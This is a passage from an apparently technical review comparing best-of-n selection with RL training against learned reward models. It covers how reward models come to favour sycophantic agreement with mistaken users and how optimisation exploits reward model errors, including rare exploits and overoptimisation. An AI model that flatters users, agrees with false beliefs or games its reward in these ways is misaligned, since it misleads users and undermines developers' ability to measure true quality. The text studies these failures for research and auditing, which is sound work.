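Sharma and colleagues also ran best-of-n with a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model. It had the same weights, but they began each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asks for honest answers that ignore the user's opinions and mistakes, and the assistant agrees. Selection with the ordinary reward model gave consistently more sycophantic answers than selection with this version, so the ordinary scores could be improved. The comparison doesn't show that selection with the ordinary model made answers more sycophantic than before, and for two of the three forms of sycophancy, it made them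 less so.

Selection reduced mimicry while training increased it, possibly because the two methods started from different language models and used the reward model on different prompts. Best-of-n scored answers to the test prompts themselves, so the reward model could pick an answer that named the right poet. Training used Anthropic's own mix of prompts, where a general habit of building on whatever the user says could be rewarded and then carry over to poems. We can't tell from the experiment whether this happened.

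A harder test used 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Sharma and colleagues compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against bare corrections, which gave no explanation, and corrections that explained the mistake. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the preference for agreement, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a related reward model, while the bare correction was a short text written by a person. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored below it 45% of the time.

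The same team then prompted the language model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select from 4,096 of its answers. Selection reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions the selected answer still agreed with the user about 75% of the time. With a judge that always prefers a truthful answer, the figure was about 25%, presumably because none of the 4,096 samples was truthful in those cases. So when a truthful answer to one of the hardest misconceptions was available, the reward model picked one only about a third of the time.

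### How raters' bias becomes a reward gap

The people who compare answers may be one source of the problem. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for traits such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user, then estimated how much each trait affected the choice. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive traits, but with everything else equal, no trait changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

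Shapira and colleagues work out when such a bias produces a reward model that favours agreement. Take a prompt with a false belief in it, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, reveal which kind the raters favour. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the logarithm of the odds that they choose the agreeing answer equals the difference between the two scores. Averaging over all mixed pairs gives

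$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right] = \bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}$$

The left side measures the raters' bias, and the right side is the *reward gap*, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the two are equal. For instance, if raters consistently prefer agreement 56% of the time, the reward gap is 0.24.

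Real raters don't follow the rule exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. Suppose all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. The gap is then certain to favour agreement if the raters' bias exceeds 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22, which a steady 56% preference would only just do.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer 57% of the time. But the reward gap, measured in log odds, is 0.405 for an ordinary agreeing answer and −9.21 for a terrible one, so the average gap is 0.95 × 0.405 − 0.05 × 9.21, or about −0.08, which slightly favours correction.

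Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this bias in three sets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claims. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
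|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs when the user is right. The last row is more worrying, but only for Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this setup is especially likely to reward sycophancy, because a person who asks a question based on a misconception will also judge the answers by it. They don't test the conjecture, and the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it.

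### Weak and strong optimisation

The average gap helps predict the effect of weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training that maximises the average reward minus a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

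When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to 1 + βr, so every answer gains or loses probability in proportion to its score. If a share p of the reference model's answers agree with the user, then

$$\text{change in the share that agree} \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Every factor except the last is positive, so the sign of the gap determines the direction. As β grows, the approximation fails because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, and a few excellent corrections can matter more than the average.

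The earlier example of a reversal under best-of-n came from this analysis: half of the answers agree and score 1, 49% are weak corrections that score 0, and 1% are excellent corrections that score 10. Under the idealised training, the share of answers that agree changes as follows:

| β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree | 50% | 52% | 52% | 49% | 29% | 0.6% |

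During training, agreement never rises above about 52%, whereas best-of-8 against the same scores raises it to 92%. The excellent corrections don't affect selection until one appears among the samples. Training responds from the start to how far one score exceeds another, so a score of 10 outweighs a score of 1 much earlier than it does in selection.

Selection and gentle training can change the rate of agreement in opposite directions. In the example where raters chose agreement in 57% of mixed pairs, an ordinary agreeing answer scores 0.41 above any correction, and a terrible one scores 9.2 below. Agreeing answers score lower than corrections on average, so very gentle training makes agreement slightly rarer. But a random agreeing answer outscores a random correction 95% of the time, so if half of the samples agree, best-of-2 raises agreement to 72.5%. Training also makes agreement more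 common once β passes about 0.04, so in this example it has the opposite effect to selection only when optimisation is very weak.

A penalty on agreement that works in training can fail under best-of-n. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example with the excellent corrections, at β = 0.2, this penalty is 0.4 points, and it keeps agreement at 50% under training. The same penalty has no effect on best-of-n, because an agreeing answer still scores 0.6 and beats a weak correction that scores 0. A penalty designed for selection has to be large enough to change which answer wins, and it needs a reliable way of detecting agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who estimated agreement from a reward model's internal state, subtracted it from the score, and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

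### How often public reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are using the question-answering part of Sharma's test set, which draws mainly on general-knowledge questions and common misconceptions. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but adds "I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the chatbot's previous answer. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: a DeBERTa-based model with about 0.4 billion parameters, an OpenLLaMA-based model with 3 billion, and Beaver, with 7 billion.

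Answers that corrected the user had the higher average score on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30 to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models despite their difference in size.

Some of the 30 to 40% may be harmless. The prompts include a version in which the user's guess is correct, and there agreement should score higher. The hidden instructions behind the answers may also have affected their tone. And because the figure only counts prompts, a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 3.

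The best-of-n test used different answers, which were ordinary samples from a version of Llama 3 without preference training. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a chart.

The measured gaps carried over from instructed answers to ordinary ones, so they can help predict what selection will do. They don't show whether agreement rises overall. If the gap favors correction on more of the prompts, total agreement could easily fall, as answer sycophancy did in Sharma's experiment.

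Shapira and colleagues also measured a PPO-trained version of the same Llama model and found it more sycophantic than the original over the full set of prompts. They used an existing open-source model rather than training one against the reward models in the test, so the comparison can't show that training exploits a given reward gap more than selection does.

### Siding with a wrong user

A reward model might favour a user's wrong answer only because it can't identify the right one. To rule this out, Fein and colleagues kept, for each of their five reward models, only the questions on which the model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a suggestion from the user.

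| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Sides with the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal reward model would have 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second. Even the best of the five gives a higher score to the answer that agrees with a mistaken user on nearly a quarter of the questions it otherwise gets right.

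In the second column, where the user suggests the correct option, DeBERTa ranks that option first only 60% of the time, although it had done so on every one of these questions before the suggestion was added. A preference for agreement can't explain this drop. Adding any text to the prompt seems to disturb DeBERTa's ranking, so much of its 63% in the first column may also be due to instability. The AllenAI model shows a preference for agreement more clearly. It almost always ranks the correct answer first when the user suggests it, but when the user suggests a wrong answer, it ranks that one first 58% of the time.

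A reward model's accuracy when the user suggests no answer is also a poor guide to how often it favors a wrong answer that the user suggests. The AllenAI model was about as accurate as Skywork-Qwen-8B on direct answers in the hedging test, but it favors a wrong user's answer more than twice as often.

Fein and colleagues tried removing one direction from the reward model's internal state, the kind of repair that had worked for hedging. This couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. They conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with information the reward model needs.

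Removing the direction for agreement takes away the unwanted bonus for agreeing with the user, but it also takes away some of the reward for correctness if the two directions overlap. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point for being correct, and 0.7 of that point lies along the direction for agreement. Only 0.3 points remain after the removal, so a wrong answer that earns 0.5 points for better wording scores higher, even when the user has suggested the right answer. If the two directions were at right angles, the correct answer would keep the whole point.

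This kind of overlap could arise if users are often right, because agreement and correctness would then occur together in the training data, and training would do little to make a reward model represent them separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about preference data, where raters may have good reasons to favour agreement with valid claims but still teach the model to associate agreement in general with reward. Undoing that association requires examples in which the user is wrong. Misplaced agreement is also harder to detect than a hedge, because a reward model has to compare what the user believes with what is true.

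### Which stage of training makes a model sycophantic?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins, rather than coming from the reward model as this section has so far suggested. They tested three families of open language models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy after each training stage. The base model learns to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better answer in each pair.

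The tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, agrees with the user's stated opinion, or flatters the user in personal advice, for example by validating feelings or avoiding direct criticism. Each cell gives the rates for the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 (3B) | OLMo 3 (7B) | Tülu 3 (8B) |
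|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way under pushback | 66% → 53% → 48% | 78% → 61% → 64% | 59% → 51% → 45% |
| Agrees with opinions | 71% → 92% → 92% | 72% → 80% → 82% | 72% → 85% → 92% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 41% → 77% → 74% | 53% → 84% → 88% | 48% → 75% → 74% |

Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning added 27 to 35 points on personal advice. It also made the models agree with opinions more often, although most of SmolLM3's increase came from an extra stage before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which followed preference training.

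The results for pushback are less clear. After fine-tuning, all three models gave in to it less often than the base models did. But SmolLM3's rate had fallen to 24.5% just before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning then more than doubled it.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal state that corresponds to agreement, checked that adding it made the model more likely to agree, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The fine-tuning and preference data had similar averages in two of the three model families. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from fine-tuning. The measure is rough and may partly reflect warmth, since high-scoring texts also tend to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

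These results are good evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these three models. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because the developers used DPO or a variant of it, which needs no separate reward model. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the agreement direction more strongly than the rejected ones did, so a reward model fitted to the same pairs could still learn to favour agreement. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger language models that had already had preference training, and this data may have passed on some of that training's effects. The three models are also small.

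The earlier stages determine how often the reference model agrees with a wrong user, and the reward model determines how selection changes that rate. A calculation with Fein's figures shows how the two combine. Suppose Skywork-Qwen-8B always scores the user's wrong answer above the right one on 24% of questions, the AllenAI model does so on 58%, and both always score the right answer higher on the rest. Suppose also that the reference model gives either the right answer or the user's wrong one, with the same probabilities on every question.

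| Reward model | Starting rate of agreement | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 30% | 19% | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 60% | 33% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 30% | 45% | 58% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 60% | 62% | 58% |

With 16 samples, the starting rate of sycophancy hardly matters, because selection has moved both reference models to the reward model's own rate. This lowers the rate for a very sycophantic model and may raise it for a more honest one, which could be why best-of-n reduced two forms of sycophancy in Sharma's experiment even though the reward model was biased.

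Cleaner fine-tuning data would help most if it made agreement with wrong users rare. If 1% of samples gave the user's wrong answer, selection with Skywork-Qwen-8B would return that answer about 3.5% of the time at n = 16, but 11% at n = 64.

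## Best-of-n and training against the same reward model

Best-of-n exposes a reward model's errors at a lower KL divergence than training does. It also needs no preparation, so it suits tests on a few hundred prompts. For a chatbot that answers millions of prompts, training usually takes less compute overall.

### The 2022 measurement

Gao and colleagues made the original comparison on language models of the GPT-3 generation. A 1.2-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, the 6-billion-parameter gold model's scores served as the measure of true quality, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised against the proxies with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. PPO ran without a KL penalty.

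Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in average gold score over the reference model. Two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(A - B\log d)$$

The constants a, b, A and B depend on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions held up well when they checked them with up to 60,000 samples. The PPO curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but a version that fixed this extrapolated much worse.

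Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so true quality peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b as the maximum score rather than the distance at which it occurs.) For PPO the slope is A − B − B log d, so true quality peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1), where the gain is B times that distance.

The curves also fall at different rates. If they hold that far out, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance (four times the KL divergence), and PPO loses its whole gain at e times its peak distance (7.4 times the KL divergence).

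The constants b and B, which account for the decline, were smaller for larger proxies. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because its answers were better to begin with, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

All these curves average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look very different. In one example, Gao and colleagues used a 12-million-parameter proxy to select answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

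| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddle about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows, but the gold score goes up and down. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so the gold score has errors too.

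### Speed per nat

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise true quality and to lower it again. Best-of-n uses KL divergence efficiently because it comes close to a mathematical limit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if the scores of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, any method that stays within K nats of that model can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-64 is 3.17 nats from the reference model, so its limit is 2.52 standard deviations. It achieves 2.34, or 93% of the limit.

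Training could in principle do slightly better. The ideal solution of KL-regularised training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr). If the scores are normally distributed, this shifts the distribution upwards without changing its width, which reaches the limit exactly. PPO's poor result per nat is therefore due to how PPO works in practice, not to training in general.

This is partly because training also changes things that don't affect the score. If a model starts writing "large" where it used to write "big", its KL divergence rises, but the proxy score and true quality may stay the same. Gao and colleagues give this as one reason not to use KL divergence to compare methods. Their other reason is that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while raising KL divergence by very few nats.

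An example of the second reason is a phrase that initially appears in 1% of answers and always makes them win. Raising its share to 50% requires a KL divergence from the reference model of at least 1.6 nats. Best-of-69 reaches the same share at 3.2 nats, because it also selects for everything else the reward model scores highly. A method that changed only how often the phrase appears could exploit this error with about half the KL divergence.

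Gao and colleagues found that the two methods behaved more similarly when compared at equal proxy scores. At first, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same true quality, but its true quality then peaked higher. By this measure, PPO doesn't look more dangerous than best-of-n, although it can keep raising the proxy score long after best-of-n requires too much compute.

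In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show that best-of-n is an ideal KL-regularised solution for a reward equal to the logarithm of the answer's quantile. This reward ignores how far one score exceeds another, and it penalises low-ranked answers more than it favours top-ranked ones. They conjecture that both features make the reward harder to exploit. The higher peak for PPO doesn't support this conjecture, though Gao and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test it.

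### Samples, compute and the number of prompts

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubled d, the square root of the KL divergence. With best-of-n, doubling d from its value at n = 16 means increasing the number of samples per prompt from 16 to about 4,200.

Someone who has limited access to a reward model, or pays per score, would count scores instead. Each DPO run in the formatting comparison used about 300,000 scores, five for each of 60,000 prompts.

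Suppose that best-of-16 and the trained model give equally high-scoring answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 more answers per prompt, so after 20,000 prompts it has generated 300,000 extra answers, as many as the training run did. If updating the weights on an answer takes three times as much compute as generating it, training uses less compute overall only after 80,000 prompts. A busy chatbot would reach either number of prompts quickly. But an auditor who runs best-of-64 on 200 prompts generates only 12,800 answers, and can learn a good deal about the reward model's common errors from them.

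Best-of-n is also faster than training for small tests, because a large cluster can generate all the samples at once, whereas training updates must run one after another.

### Repeated selection

Selection becomes much more efficient if a language model learns to imitate the winners and then supplies the samples for another round. Suppose a model has perfectly learned to answer as best-of-m would. One of its answers lies at or below quantile u of the original ranking with probability u^m, because all m samples would have to lie there. The best of n such answers lies at or below u only if all n do, which has probability

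$$(u^m)^n = u^{nm}$$

If a model is trained to match its own best-of-n distribution exactly, taking the best of m samples from it under the same reward model gives exactly the distribution of best-of-nm from the original model. Three rounds at n = 16 therefore reach best-of-4,096 (16 × 16 × 16) with only 48 samples per training prompt. Twelve rounds at n = 2 reach the same point with 24.

For a phrase that always wins but occurs in only 0.1% of the reference model's answers, the rounds make a large difference:

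| Procedure | Samples per prompt | Answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| One round of best-of-16 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Two rounds | 32 | 23% |
| Three rounds | 48 | 98% |
| A single best-of-48 | 48 | 4.7% |

Sessa and colleagues use this property by repeatedly training a language model to imitate best-of-n sampling from a recent copy of itself, with n as small as 2. They keep n small because the target distribution depends on the (n−1)th power of an estimated quantile, so a large n magnifies any error in the estimate.

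Real models don't learn perfectly, and rare traits give them little to learn from. With 1,000 training prompts and 16 samples for each, the phrase would appear in about 16 of the 16,000 samples. A model that learned each prompt separately would pick up the phrase on only about 16 prompts. To match the table, it has to generalise from these to the other prompts. Language models often do this, but ordinary best-of-n can't, because it starts again from the reference model on every prompt.

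Repeated selection still uses only the reward model's scores. An auditor who can train a language model can therefore find much rarer exploits than with plain best-of-n, even without access to the reward model's internals.

### Policy gradients and rare traits

Policy-gradient training also builds on its own results, but it can be very slow to start on a rare trait. A toy model shows why. Suppose a share p of answers has an all-or-nothing trait, all answers with it score Δ points more than all answers without it, and a single adjustable number θ controls how often it appears:

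$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Increasing θ raises the average score at the rate Δp(1−p), and a policy-gradient step changes θ in proportion to this slope. The share p in turn changes by p(1−p) for each unit of θ. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto \Delta\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

The trait spreads about 640 times faster at 50% than at 1%. A rare trait spreads slowly both because few samples contain it and because each change in θ barely changes its share. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues derive the same squared factors in *Ray Interference* (2019) for a small decision problem in which the right action earns 1 and any other action earns 0. Here, the two rewards differ by Δ instead of 1.

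Solving the equation gives the time it takes for half of all answers to have the trait. The table shows this time as a multiple of the time needed from a starting share of 10%. The last column gives the strength β at which half the answers have the trait under the ideal KL-regularised solution, if Δ is 1.

| Starting share | Samples for an even chance under best-of-n | Time to reach 50% in the toy model | Strength β needed by the ideal solution |
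|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 69 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 76 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | about 700,000 | about 75,000 | 13.8 |

For rare traits, training time and the number of samples needed for best-of-n both grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the trait's frequency in the reference model's outputs. By that standard, policy-gradient training is no better than selection at finding something the reference model almost never writes. Its advantage is that the trained model keeps the trait once training has found it. When a trait's frequency rises from 1% to 50% during training, almost half of that time is spent getting from 1% to 2%, so a developer watching the frequency may see very little change for a long time and then a sudden rise.

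The ideal solution instead multiplies the odds of the trait by e^(βΔ), so the trait's share grows at the rate Δp(1−p) as β increases. That growth is only 25 times faster at 50% than at 1%, and the β needed to reach a given share grows with the logarithm of the trait's rarity. Suppose an exploit occurs in one answer in a million and earns 5 extra points, while all other answers score the same. At β = 3, the ideal solution produces the exploit in 77% of answers, while best-of-64 returns it 0.006% of the time. An actual training run that samples 300,000 answers from a model with that starting rate has only a 26% chance of sampling the exploit even once.

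The exponential formula describes where training would end up with unlimited time and perfect gradients, but not how long that would take. Theoretical results that rely on it, including those of Shapira and colleagues on flattery, can therefore overstate how soon a real run finds a rare exploit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve true quality. The penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

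The toy model leaves out several features of real training. PPO usually runs with an optimiser that rescales gradients, so small gradients slow learning less. GRPO usually divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation. In the toy model with large groups, this cancels Δ and cuts the factor of 640 to about 127. A language model also uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns about bold text on one prompt can spread to others. In the formatting comparison, PPO raised the share of answers with bold text from 0.4% to 23%, so a feature that starts out rare can still become common in real runs.

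Shared weights can also slow learning. In Schaul and colleagues' example, two tasks share a parameter, and progress on one reduces performance on the other. The learner often masters one task first, then stays on a plateau for a long time before learning the other. If exploits compete in the same way, a training run might show one exploit for a while before the next appears. This is speculation, since their examples are tiny compared with a language model.

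### How far apart the scores are

Unlike best-of-n, policy-gradient training depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. If we halve every gap, the toy model learns at half the speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider the variance of the proxy score among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including true quality, is at least proportional to

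$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so the team also tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models. One of them ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers similar scores. Training against it improved true quality significantly more slowly than training against less accurate reward models with more widely spread scores. With best-of-n, however, a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is the best possible choice, however small the gaps between scores.

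After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy score and 0.83 with the gain in true quality. These correlations are rough because they come from only about half a dozen reward models.

Variance in reward speeds up training whether it comes from real differences in quality or from an exploit. Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models. The one with the lowest benchmark score, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest gains in proxy score, but not the largest gains in true quality. A reward model that strongly overrates some common trait may seem effective for training early on because its score rises quickly.

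The two methods can therefore expose different errors first. A tiny bonus for bold text can decide which answer best-of-n picks on easy questions, but in training it contributes little to the gradient compared with a trait worth several points. Both methods will quickly expose a large bonus for a common trait.

### Training that uses scores alone

*Evolution strategies* update a language model's weights without computing gradients. They add random noise to the weights to create many slightly different models, score each model's answers, and move the weights towards the versions that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) claims that this method is less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit a reward. If that held for learned reward models, an auditor might need gradient-based training to find some of their errors.

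The experiment behind the claim used a formula instead of a reward model. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, and the formula compared each answer's length with that of the shortest correct answer. There were two training prompts, "Solve: 3 + 5 =" and a question about whether penguins can fly, and eight test prompts. Both methods used 30 answers per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, and the team ran each setting four times.

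GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when it had no KL penalty or a very weak one, but stronger penalties prevented this. Evolution strategies never produced such strings, although they had no KL penalty. They also achieved a similar reward at a lower KL divergence, for instance 0.92 at 0.8 nats, compared with 0.91 at 1.6 nats for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies avoid fragile exploits because they favour weights whose neighbours also score well. Such a method would tend to avoid a string of symbols that works only for one precise setting of the weights. This is plausible, but the same mechanism would offer less protection against exploits in fluent prose. A model that tends to pad its answers will probably still pad them after a small change to its weights, so its neighbours would score well too. The experiment used only two training prompts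 and a formula that ignores meaning, so it can't show how either method would respond to a learned preference for length or flattery.

### Newer models and a direct test

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n part of Gao and colleagues' experiment with current models. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they recorded the highest true quality best-of-n reached at any n.

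This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data helped a little less than the one before. The exact form is uncertain because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square-root form. The plain logarithm fitted slightly better when the training labels contained noise.

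Aouad and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential formula, which they applied by reweighting the same 8,192 answers. This is a useful check on the theory, but it doesn't compare selection with training, because no model's weights changed. Reweighting can't produce a trait that none of the 8,192 answers had, whereas training could eventually produce it. They leave tests with policy training to future work.

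The formatting comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a direct test of speed, but it can't show which method is faster. A direct test would start both methods from the same reference model and use the same reward model and one trait, such as bold text. At regular points in training, researchers would record the share of responses with the trait, the KL divergence, the number of scores used and the total compute, then compare them with the same figures for best-of-n. Repeating the test with traits that start at 1% and 40% would also show how much of the toy model's slow start occurs in a real language model.

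## At how many samples true quality starts to fall

In best-of-n sampling, adding samples never lowers the average proxy score, but beyond some number it can lower true quality. In one recent experiment, true quality started to fall somewhere between 2 and 48 samples. In another, it had not fallen by 256. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the turning point depended on the size of the proxy reward model. These figures are hard to compare because the turning point depends on the task as well as the reward model.

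### Two things that move the turning point

Suppose a reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, except that wrong answers containing a certain exploit outscore everything. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer if at least one sample is correct and none contains the exploit. If a share c of the reference model's answers are correct and a share p contain the exploit, the chance of this is

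$$(1-p)^n - (1-p-c)^n$$

| Correct answers | Answers with the exploit | Best n | Accuracy at the best n | At n = 64 | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 8 | 91% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 12 | 99% | 94% | 60% |
| 4% | 1% | 40 | 54% | 49% | 0.6% |

Making the exploit ten times rarer moves the turning point only from 8 samples to 12, although it changes accuracy at n = 64 a lot. Making correct answers ten times rarer moves it from 8 to 40, with no change in the reward model. On a hard task, the chance of having sampled a correct answer keeps rising over more samples, which hides the growing harm from the exploit. A late turning point can therefore mean a hard task rather than a good reward model, so it's useful to know how far quality falls as well as where it starts to fall.

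### When a fall has to come

Khalaf and colleagues' analysis allows four patterns in true quality as n grows in best-of-n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They nevertheless call a rise followed by a fall inevitable. The eventual direction depends on the responses the reward model scores highest, since a large enough n selects only from those. If true quality decreases as the proxy score increases among these responses, it must eventually fall as n grows.

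One test of whether true quality rises at first is its slope at the very bottom of the reward ranking. Shapira and colleagues' exact formula gives a better test for the step from one sample to two. True quality rises at that step if it is positively correlated with the reward quantile among answers to the same prompt. If that correlation is positive and true quality slopes downward at the very top of the ranking, true quality must rise and later fall, though the fall may come only at a number of samples too large for anyone to use.

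The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues also claim that it never can, whatever the shape of true quality. Suppose the bottom half of the ranking is bad, the answers from there to the 99th percentile are good, those from there to the 99.99th percentile are bad, and the top 0.01% are good. The chance that the selected answer is good is then 49% at n = 1, 92% at n = 7, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. Their proof mistakenly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Gui and colleagues' result, that the curve has no more turns than the underlying curve, doesn't have this problem.

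When true quality has a single peak, the position of that peak in the ranking gives a good idea of the turning point. In an invented example by Khalaf and colleagues, the best answers lie at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy score, and the answers at the very top are worthless. On a scale where the best possible answer scores 1, average true quality works out as follows:

| n | 1 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 1,000 |
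|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Quality is highest at n = 12 and n = 13, which tie. If the same kind of curve peaked at the 99th percentile, quality would start to fall at about n = 100.

### Small reward models and noisy labels

Khalaf and colleagues tested how often such falls occur with trained reward models, using prompts from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback (Dubois et al., 2023). A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had written 12,600 answers to each prompt, and AlpacaFarm's reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the true scores. The proxies were Pythia models with 44 million parameters. The team trained them on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with random errors in either none or 25% of the labels, and repeated each setting with four random seeds.

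True quality rose and then fell in some runs even without label errors, but the pattern was clearer with them. Random errors hide part of the signal, so chance patterns in the training data affect the scores more, even though the errors themselves don't favour any particular trait.

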